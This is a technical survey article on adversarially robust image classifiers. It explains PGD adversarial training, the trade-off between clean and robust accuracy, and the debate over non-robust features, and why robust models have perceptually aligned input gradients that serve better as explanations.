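# Transfer and generative benefits of adversarially robust representations

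## How adversarial training changes what a model learns

Adversarially robust representations are the internal features a neural network learns when its training includes worst-case changes to the input. Researchers devised this adversarial training as a defence, because ordinary image classifiers fail when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. It lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, but from 2018 onwards researchers found that it also changes the network in ways unrelated to security. The features often serve better as a starting point for new tasks, the gradients of the output with respect to the pixels resemble the objects in the picture, and the classifier can generate and edit images.

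An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. In a deep network, all layers but the last compute a representation of the image, which is the vector of the penultimate layer's activations. The last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of these activations. Because this last step is only linear, most of what the network has learned is in the representation.

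An adversarial perturbation is a small, bounded change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network that correctly labelled 92.20% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. When an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, accuracy fell to 0.00%.

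### The objective and one training step

Standard training looks for the network weights θ that minimise the expected loss over pairs of an image x and its label y from a data distribution D:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

The loss L is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximisation inside the expectation:

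$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The set S contains every perturbation δ that the attacker may use. The inner maximisation finds the perturbation with the highest loss for each image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. If the highest loss is small, the loss is small everywhere in S, so a good solution protects against all attacks within the set, including ones not yet devised.

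In most work, S contains all perturbations whose size, in some norm, is at most ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ bound allows every value in the image to change by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 bound allows small changes to many values or larger changes to a few. Values of ε are therefore not directly comparable between the two norms. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If these are scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 allows perturbations of ℓ2 length up to about 1.7, whereas a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by slightly more than 2/255.

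Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which for the ℓ∞ norm repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Their CIFAR-10 training used ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, with seven steps of size α = 2. Each training step first moves every image in the batch to a random point within its allowed region. A forward and a backward pass then give the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and every pixel value shifts by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. Any value now more than 8 away from the original moves back to the limit, which is the projection Π. After seven rounds, the algorithm computes the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels and updates the weights as usual.

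PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues checked its results by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with nearly the same loss and no extreme outliers. They conclude that an attack using only gradients is unlikely to find a much higher loss, though isolated points with higher loss might exist.

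Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass, which is about as much computation as a weight update in standard training. With k attack steps followed by one weight update, each batch takes roughly k + 1 times as much computation as in standard training, or about eight times as much when k is seven.

### The cost in accuracy

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images (clean accuracy). Tsipras and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at several ℓ∞ bounds and attacked each network within the bound used to train it.

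| ε (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy, standard model | Clean accuracy, robust model | Accuracy under attack, standard model | Accuracy under attack, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20% | 89.64% | 0.99% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 92.20% | 86.54% | 0.08% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 0.00% | 41.93% |

Network size affects how much clean accuracy is lost in adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found a smaller loss at ε = 8 when they used a network with layers ten times wider. Clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the robust model kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Some of their small networks learned nothing under adversarial training and assigned every image to one class, though they learned well from clean images.

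The drop surprised people who expected adversarial training to help because they saw it as an especially demanding form of data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of images to the training set. Tsipras and colleagues found that it does help when training images are scarce, most clearly on the MNIST handwritten digits, but the advantage shrank and then reversed as they added training data. At 8/255, mixing clean images into every batch raised the robust model's clean accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72% but lowered its accuracy under attack from 41.93% to 37.56%.

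### A worked example of the trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues explained the drop with a classification problem simple enough to work by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. We use d = 900 and η = 0.1.

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 54% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 900 matches it about 99.9% of the time. The average still has mean 0.1y, but its standard deviation is 1/√900, or 1/30, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use the weak features, because the strong feature alone gives only 95% accuracy.

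An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.2, an ℓ∞ bound of 2η, can move each weak feature's mean from 0.1y to −0.1y. The average is then right only about 0.1% of the time. A shift of a fifth of a standard deviation is hard to notice in any one weak feature, but all 900 shifts point the same way, so they add up in the average. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.8 at worst, which does not change its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone keeps its 95% accuracy.

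No classifier can avoid this trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The attack gives the weak features of a +1 example the same distribution that those of a −1 example had before the attack, so a classifier loses under attack whatever accuracy it gains from them on clean data. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the strong feature matches the label with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. More data would not remove this limit, because it comes from the distribution itself.

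Adversarial training discards the weak features because an attack can reduce the margin (the score in favour of the correct label) by more than they add to it. For a linear classifier, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.1 to the average margin, but the perturbation subtracts 0.2, so the best weight is zero. A unit on the strong feature adds 0.9, and the perturbation subtracts the same 0.2. A feature is therefore worth using only if its correlation with the label exceeds a threshold set by ε. Tsipras and colleagues observed such a threshold in linear classifiers that told the digit 5 from the digit 7. Standard training put weight even on pixels with a faint correlation to the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a cut-off that depended on ε.

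The example has this conflict by design, because none of its features is both accurate enough to reach 99% and large enough to stay predictive after the shift. Whether photographs are like this is an empirical question.

### Robust and non-robust features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they are. In their framework a feature is any function f from images to real numbers, scaled to mean zero and variance one. With labels of ±1, a feature is ρ-useful if its expected product with the label is at least some positive ρ, and γ-robustly useful if the same holds, for some positive γ, after the worst allowed perturbation:

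$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in S} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful feature that fails the robust condition is a non-robust feature. In the worked example, the strong feature scores 0.9 on clean data and 0.7 under attack, while each weak feature scores 0.1 on clean data and −0.1 under attack. The hypothesis is that natural images contain many such weak features, which are predictive but fragile and mostly invisible to people. Under this hypothesis, standard training picks them up because any correlation with the label can help reduce the loss, and adversarial perturbations work by reversing them.

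In one test, they built a training set that removed non-robust features as far as possible. For each target image in CIFAR-10, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and altered its pixels by gradient descent until its representation in a robust model matched the target's. They gave the resulting image the target's label. Any feature that the robust model did not use came from the random starting image and so had no correlation with the label. They then trained a new network on these images in the standard way, without adversarial attacks. As a control, they repeated the construction with a standard model's representation. The bounds below are in the ℓ2 norm.

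| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from a robust model's features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from a standard model's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training can produce a fairly robust network if the data contain mainly robust features. The gain is partial (48.20% against 82.48%), and the method still requires adversarial training, because a robust model is needed to rebuild the images.

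The other experiment isolates the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image, within an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, until a standard model assigned it to a target class, and then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting set looks mislabelled. In one version the target class was random. In the other, all images of a class had the same wrong target, so every cat, for example, was slightly altered and labelled "deer". A network that learned the visible content of this second set would call cats deer on the real test set and score close to zero.

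New networks trained on these sets did far better than guessing on unaltered test images. On CIFAR-10, they reached 63.3% accuracy with random targets and 43.7% with fixed wrong targets, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet (a much larger photograph collection) reduced to nine animal groups, the figures were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed wrong targets, compared with 96.6% for the original data. Only the perturbations linked the images to useful labels, so they must have carried information that holds for real images.

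The worked example treats features as either kept or dropped. Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case where the change is gradual. Two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance Σ, and the most accurate classifier weights the input by Σ⁻¹μ. If the data vary very little in some direction, even a tiny difference between the classes earns that direction a large weight, and a small push along it changes the prediction. Under ℓ2-bounded adversarial training with small ε, the learned mean stays the same but the learned covariance becomes

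$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where λ falls as ε grows. The learned variance never goes below 1/λ in any direction, however small the true variance, and this caps the weight that a narrow direction can receive. They read adversarial training accordingly as a prior, a preference about which features to use that comes from the choice of norm and ε and not from the data.

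### Objections

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims and published six comments with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) record several successful replications and no failed ones in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, and the disagreement was about how to interpret the results.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the relabelled images might contain faint traces of robust features. A perturbation towards "cat" could make a picture slightly more cat-like in the ordinary sense, and a network could learn from that. Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten provably robust features. With the random-target set, it reached 23.5% on the real CIFAR-10 test images, well above chance, so leakage accounts for a good part of that set's result. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which matches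 the ImageNet figure, but the CIFAR-10 total in Ilyas and colleagues' table is 63.3%. With the fixed-target set, the classifier reached 6.81%, below chance. The fixed-target result of 43.7% is therefore more trustworthy, as Goh also concluded.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples carry no useful information. He searched for perturbations that fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task from different random initializations. Under an ℓ∞ bound, these perturbations fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but moved a freshly trained network to the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for ordinary PGD perturbations. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment with them, test accuracy was 2.5%, against 23.7% with PGD. In the PGD version, the network followed the visible content more often than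 the perturbation under the ℓ∞ bound (40.4% against 23.7%), but less often under an ℓ2 bound (27.3% against 33.2%).

He also built a data set of nearly all-black and all-white images in which vulnerability comes purely from overfitting. A simple classifier for it withstands changes of 0.9 per pixel, but a deep network that had fitted the 10% of training labels that were deliberately wrong misclassified images after changes of only 0.01.

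Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that adversarial examples can come from such defects, and say they never meant to rule this out. They claim that fixing the defects would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations support a link they had already reported between how well perturbations transfer to other networks and how much a new network can learn from them.

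Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, doubted that adversarial perturbations are special. He trained a network on unmodified images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to the real test set. The labels in such experiments come from another model's mistakes, which carry information about what that model learned. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the same process occurs in their own experiment. In both cases, they argue, the new network recovers the features of the old one, and it could not score well on real images if those features were useless.

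The definition of a non-robust feature is a weaker point. Nakkiran notes that for any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that takes the same values on all natural images and differs only elsewhere, so every data set has non-robust features by definition. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one also meets the definition. The fixed-target experiment is evidence against such mixtures as an explanation of the results, because a perturbation would flip only the useless part, and the new network would then learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label. But no definition in the discussion captured exactly what the experiments had found.

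Later work has not settled the question. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes to judge a feature by whether it stays useful across different learning paradigms, a stricter test than correlation with one set of labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points to another cause, superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap. The part of the hypothesis that matters most for the quality of representations is the modest claim that adversarial training makes a network give up some signals that are predictive on its own task and keep those that survive small changes to the image.

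### Judging a representation by other means

Researchers can measure what a network has learned by its accuracy on the original task or by how well it transfers to a new one. In fixed-feature transfer, they freeze the pretrained network and train only a new linear classifier on its representation, so the result depends on what that representation already contains. In full-network fine-tuning, they start from the pretrained weights and update all of them on the new task, so training can repair or replace features that do not suit that task.

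Two common scores for generated images rely on Inception, an existing image classifier. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) fits a normal distribution to Inception's features for real images and another to its features for generated images, then measures the distance between them; lower is better. The Inception Score (IS) uses only generated images and is higher when Inception classifies each one confidently and the classes vary across the set.

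Robust models can do better than standard models on measures other than accuracy on the original task. Tsipras and colleagues found that the input gradients of robust models follow the edges of objects, while those of standard models look like noise. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) later reported that robust models trained on ImageNet matched or beat standard ones on a suite of 12 new classification tasks, despite being less accurate on ImageNet itself. Accuracy on the original task is therefore not a reliable guide to the quality of a representation.

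## Why the gradients of robust models look like objects

The input gradient of a classifier has one number for each pixel value in an image. Each number gives the rate at which an output of the network changes as that pixel value changes and the others stay fixed. This output may be the loss, as in a PGD step, or the score of one class. Backpropagation, which is used to compute weight updates in training, can also compute the input gradient by continuing the backward pass past the first layer to the pixels, without changing the weights. Because the gradient has the same shape as the image, researchers can display it as a picture.

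Tsipras and colleagues plotted the loss gradient as images and saw noise for standard models and object edges for robust ones. For handwritten digits, they coloured positive values blue and negative values red. For photographs, they clipped the values to within three standard deviations of the mean and rescaled them to the range 0 to 1, with no other processing.

Rescaling hides the size of the gradient, which also differs between standard and robust models. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, compared two ImageNet models with the same transformer architecture. The absolute values of the loss gradient summed to an average of 3,892 in the standard model and 37 in the robust one.

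Tsipras and colleagues also followed the gradient over many steps by running PGD from a test image, within a bound much larger than the one used in training. The result often looked like an example of another class when the model was robust, but like a noisy copy of the original when the model was standard. This is evidence against gradient obfuscation, in which a model resists attack only because its gradients are useless to an attacker.

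The term "perceptually aligned gradients" covers two observations about robust models. A single gradient highlights the relevant parts of an image, and a series of gradient steps gives an image the visible features of a chosen class. Image generation with robust classifiers is based on the second observation. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that a model trained to ignore small pixel changes has to resemble human vision more closely, because people ignore such changes too. They called these experiments "only exploratory", and their suggestion does not explain why the gradient traces objects instead of shrinking everywhere.

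### Robustness without adversarial training

PGD builds each perturbation from the network's own gradients, so the pattern could be a by-product of training on them. To test this, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, turned to randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over random noise:

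$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+z)\big]$$

The average changes slowly as x moves, and one can use its value at x to prove that the predicted class stays the same within a certain ℓ2 distance. The base network f, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, was trained on images with random noise added, without any adversarial attack.

Kaur and colleagues used a noise level of σ = 0.5 and moved each image towards a target class with PGD, averaging the gradient over 20 noise samples at every step. They allowed an ℓ2 distance of 40 with pixel values between 0 and 1, which is a change of about 0.1 per value if spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image. The images gained recognisable features of the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network, while a standard network produced only grain. At σ = 1.00 the procedure tended to produce one coherent object, and at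 σ = 0.25 it scattered fragments of the object across the image.

These results are example pictures, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the pattern by correlating the logarithm of the gradient's size with the logarithm of edge strength across the pixels of each image. Over 10,000 ImageNet validation images, the average correlation was −0.45 for a standard model, whose gradient therefore tends to be larger in flat regions, and +0.56 for an adversarially trained one. It was also +0.56 for a network trained only on unaltered images, with a penalty on the size of its input gradient. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255, that network had 51.58% accuracy, compared with 56.16% for adversarial training. Aligned gradients therefore occur with at least three different methods of making a model robust.

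### A linear example

A classifier with two inputs shows how robustness can change the direction of a gradient. Suppose all examples of class +1 lie at (1, 0) and all examples of class −1 at (−1, 0). A linear classifier predicts the sign of the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so the score's input gradient is the weight vector (w₁, w₂). Because the second input is zero in every example, w₂ has no effect on the training loss, and gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. The weights (1, 3) and (1, 0) both classify the data perfectly with a margin of 1, but the gradient (1, 3) points mostly along an axis on which the data never vary.

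An attacker with an ℓ2 bound of ε can reduce the margin by ε times the length of the weight vector:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = w_1-\varepsilon\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$$

With ε = 0.5, the worst-case margin for the weights (1, 3) is 1 − 0.5·√10, or about −0.58, so every example can be perturbed enough to be misclassified. For the weights (1, 0) the margin is 0.5, and every example stays correctly classified. The worst perturbation of the point (1, 0) under the weights (1, 3) is about (−0.16, −0.47), mostly along the unused axis. The distance from the data to the decision boundary is the absolute score divided by the length of the weight vector, a standard formula restated as a lemma in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026). This distance is 0.32 for (1, 3) and 1 for (1, 0).

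During adversarial training, the attack gives each +1 example a second coordinate with the opposite sign to w₂ and each −1 example one with the same sign, so every update pulls w₂ towards zero. This removes the gradient component that points off the data without reducing the classifier's clean accuracy.

Deep networks have a similar freedom in their gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), who showed that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its loss and accuracy stay the same. One way to change the gradients is to add the same function of the image to every class score. This changes the gradient of each score but not the class probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. Adversarial training does not prevent this change, because the loss under attack also stays the same. It does limit the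 freedom in the linear example, where predictions are correct on the data but change quickly near it.

### Off-manifold robustness

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) extended this reasoning to deep networks. They assume that images lie on a data manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of pixel values. (This differs from a network's perceptual manifold, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to a class with high confidence.) At each image x, the directions along the surface form the tangent space. A projection matrix P keeps the part of a vector that lies in this space, and the remainder is off-manifold.

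Two ratios describe a model f near x. One compares how much its output changes under off-manifold noise with the change under noise in all directions. The other is the off-manifold share of the squared gradient.

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2} \qquad\qquad \frac{\|\nabla f(x)-P\,\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

Srinivas and colleagues prove that the ratios become equal as the variance of the normally distributed noise u goes to zero. For very small noise, the output changes by the product of the gradient and the noise, so off-manifold noise affects the output only through the off-manifold part of the gradient. In the linear example, both ratios are 0.9 for the weights (1, 3) and 0 for (1, 0). With larger noise, the equality also depends on the curvature of the manifold, since a long step off a strongly curved surface can land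 on another part of it.

A gradient along the data manifold could still highlight the background, because backgrounds vary between real images too. Srinivas and colleagues therefore split an image into signal and distractor. The distractor is the largest set of pixels whose content is statistically independent of the label, and the signal is the rest. In photographs of cats and dogs whose backgrounds are unrelated to the animal, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. The signal manifold is the surface formed by the signal alone.

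They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the true class probabilities and so has the highest accuracy possible. If all classes are equally common, its gradient is

$$\nabla\log p(y{=}i\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid y{=}i)-\sum_j p(y{=}j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid y{=}j)$$

Each gradient on the right describes how the density of real images changes around x, so their combination lies along the data manifold. In the distractor pixels, these gradients are the same for every class, and the probabilities in the sum add up to one, so the two terms cancel. The gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier is therefore zero on the distractor and lies on the signal manifold. The derivation also needs densities away from the manifold, where real images have zero probability, and Srinivas and colleagues get them from a slightly noisy version of the data.

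Srinivas and colleagues propose two hypotheses that link this result to actual networks. The first is that gradients look right to people exactly when they lie on the signal manifold, and the second is that robust training moves a network towards this state. They prove neither, but they give a reason for expecting the second. Robust training penalises sensitivity equally in all directions, while the classification loss depends only on the network's outputs on real images. Training should therefore lower sensitivity off the manifold first, because lowering it along the manifold conflicts with the classification loss, which needs the output to change between classes. If this is right, accuracy should fall once a network starts to lose sensitivity along the manifold.

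### Measurements on trained networks

To test this, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using a gradient penalty, randomized smoothing or ℓ2 adversarial training, each at many strengths and with ten random seeds. They estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code (here 128 numbers) and reconstructs it. This gave 128 on-manifold directions at each image, out of 3,072. They added random noise of a fixed size, either along these directions or perpendicular to them, and measured the change in the ResNet's output.

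They distinguish three regimes as the strength of robust training increases:

| Regime | Sensitivity to off-manifold noise | Sensitivity to on-manifold noise | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Higher than on-manifold at first, then falling | Roughly constant | High | Noise-like |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than on-manifold | Roughly constant | Still high | Perceptually aligned |
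| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | Alignment declines |

The pattern was the same for all three training methods, and accuracy fell together with on-manifold sensitivity, as they had predicted.

To put a number on alignment, they needed something to compare the gradients with. Nobody has the Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs, so they used the score of the data distribution, ∇ log p(x | y), which is the direction in which an image becomes more probable. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, provide an estimate of it. If D(x, σ) is the model's guess at the clean image behind a noisy x, the score is

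$$\nabla\log p(x,\sigma)=\frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

The likeness between score and gradient was measured with LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they cause in an older classifier, AlexNet. This metric matches human judgements of similarity well. On CIFAR-10, the likeness rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. It also rose with robustness on ImageNet. On a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet, where the experiments also included excessively robust models, both likeness and accuracy eventually fell.

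Another experiment used images that each contained an MNIST digit and a distractor, the letter "A", placed at random above or below the digit. The letter was the same in every image and carried no information about the label. A standard network tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

The evidence is stronger for the data manifold than for the signal manifold. The diffusion score describes the whole image, including any distractor, so a gradient can resemble it without singling out the object. Only the experiment with the letter tests whether gradients single out the object, and it uses very simple images. Srinivas and colleagues also point out that a data set with many diverse classes may have no distractor, because backgrounds then help to predict the label. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is probably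 such a data set, so the theory does little to explain why its robust gradients should favour the object over the background.

Off-manifold directions also cannot account for everything that robust training removes. In Tsipras and colleagues' worked example with 900 weak features, the data vary in every direction, so no direction is off-manifold, but adversarial training still drops the weak features.

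The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that something similar happens with photographs. Networks trained on perturbations built from the noise-like part of a standard gradient classified real test images far better than chance, which would not have happened if that part lay entirely off the manifold. Robust training therefore seems to remove directions that are irrelevant to real images, without reducing accuracy, but also directions that are predictive but fragile, which does reduce it.

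### Training for aligned gradients alone

If robustness produces aligned gradients, the converse may hold as well. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by adding a term for gradient direction to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{CE}(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{C}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\,g(x,t)\big)\Big]$$

Here f_t is the score for class t, C is the number of classes, and g(x, t) is a target gradient. Training uses only unaltered images, and the added term constrains the direction of each gradient but not its size.

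The target gradients could not come from a robust model, because that would make the argument circular. Ganz and colleagues tried four kinds of target. Three point from the image x to a representative of class t: an arbitrary training image, the mean of all images in the class, or the nearest image in a sample from the class. The fourth uses diffusion models. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log p(t | x) is the score with the class label minus the score without it. Ganz and colleagues computed this difference at a medium noise level, because the two scores are almost identical at low noise and lose their connection to the particular image at high noise.

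The first experiment used a two-dimensional data set that closely resembles the linear example above, with all points on the line x₂ = 2x₁. A small network classified the test points perfectly both with the gradient term (using nearest-neighbour targets) and without it. Under a PGD attack too small to move a point into the other class's region, accuracy was 75.5% with the term and 0.0% without it.

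For CIFAR-10, they measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The results for ResNet-18 were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned to one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned to class means | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned to nearest neighbours | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
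| Aligned to diffusion scores | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Alignment alone gives substantial robustness. With diffusion targets, it comes close to adversarial training under the ℓ2 attack, though it lowers clean accuracy more. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under the ℓ2 attack was 29.25% with diffusion targets and 30.51% with ℓ2 adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, diffusion targets gave 25.21%, compared with 2.37% for standard training.

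The method did better than adversarial training in settings where adversarial training struggles. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, its robust accuracy under the ℓ2 attack was 65.96%, compared with 46.33% for the better of two adversarially trained models. For a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the figures were 61.02% and 42.99%.

Targets that use one image per class raised robust accuracy from zero to 46.63%, even though the direction from a photograph to an arbitrary picture of a cat poorly describes how a person would make that photograph more cat-like. However, the difference between two real images contains little of the noise that lies off the data manifold. The experiment is therefore good evidence that gradients along the data manifold make a classifier robust, and weaker evidence that likeness to human perception does so.

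Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a similar test on full ImageNet. They trained a network so that its class-score gradients matched a map of the image's edges. It reached 35.02% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255, compared with 0% for standard training and 56.16% for adversarial training. They regard this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. However, the edge-trained network's gradients correlated more with edges than the adversarially trained network's did (+0.61 against +0.56), yet it was much less robust, so the degree of edge alignment does not determine how robust a network is. Aligning the loss gradient to the edges instead did not give good results.

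### Gradients as explanations

All of this depends on a loose notion of alignment. Ganz and colleagues note that no quantitative metric for it exists, and they judged it by eye from the images that large targeted attacks produced. Edge correlation and similarity to a diffusion model's score are substitutes, but both have limitations. For instance, an edge map depends only on the image, so a gradient that traced the background as closely as the object would still correlate well with it.

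For the same reason, a gradient that looks like the object need not explain the model's decision. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) cites earlier tests of several popular explanation methods that produce cleaner pictures than the plain gradient. The pictures stayed the same when researchers randomised the network's weights or the training labels, so they could not have reflected what the network had learned.

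Shah and colleagues tested the assumption behind gradient explanations that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They ranked the pixels in each image by gradient size and made two versions of the data set, one keeping only the top k per cent of pixels and the other only the bottom k per cent, with all other pixels set to zero. They then trained a new network on each version. If the assumption holds, the network trained on the top pixels should be more accurate. With a random ranking, the two networks should be equally accurate.

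For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest. But simple fully connected standard networks passed on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and did about as well as a random ranking on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images. For robust models, the difference was positive on all four data sets and grew with the ε used in training.

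Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this test shows which pixels are informative for a new network, but not which ones the original network used. They therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset for which it is known what part of the image the networks use. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains the digit 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern with no information. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the uninformative block changed almost none of their predictions. But the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

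Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also marks places where the informative feature appears in other images. When they fixed the digit in the top block, the gradients of standard networks highlighted only that block. They also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified setting, where the signal appears at one position chosen at random from several candidates and all other positions contain only noise. In this setting, a very wide network with one hidden layer has a maximum-margin solution whose gradient is equally large at all candidate positions and zero elsewhere.

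They illustrated the theorem with inputs that have ten coordinates. One of the first five equals the label, +1 or −1, and the rest are zero. A standard network gave equal gradients to all of the first five, while the gradients of a network robust to ℓ∞ changes of 0.35 singled out the one that held the signal. This is probably because an attacker can change all five at once, which lowers the margin of a classifier that adds them up from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75. A classifier that uses only the coordinate with the signal keeps a margin of 1 − 0.35 = 0.65.

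The leaked gradient correctly describes the standard network's sensitivity. A gradient measures how the output would change if the input changed, and a digit starting to appear in the empty block would change the score. But this sensitivity does not necessarily show what the network relied on in a given image. In robust models, the parts of an image that the output is sensitive to are more often the parts the network relied on, so their gradients are better explanations.

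*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to find altered images that a classifier would label differently, and cites off-manifold robustness as a reason for choosing them. But a robust model's gradient explains only that model. A standard network for the same task may rely on fragile features that people cannot see, in which case a clean outline of the object would be a misleading explanation of its predictions.

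## Recovering images and judging similarity from robust features

The previous section used gradients of a single network output, such as the loss or a class score. A representation consists of many numbers (2,048 in a ResNet-50), and researchers can search for images that produce a given representation. If the representation records what people see in a picture, two images with nearly the same representation should look alike.

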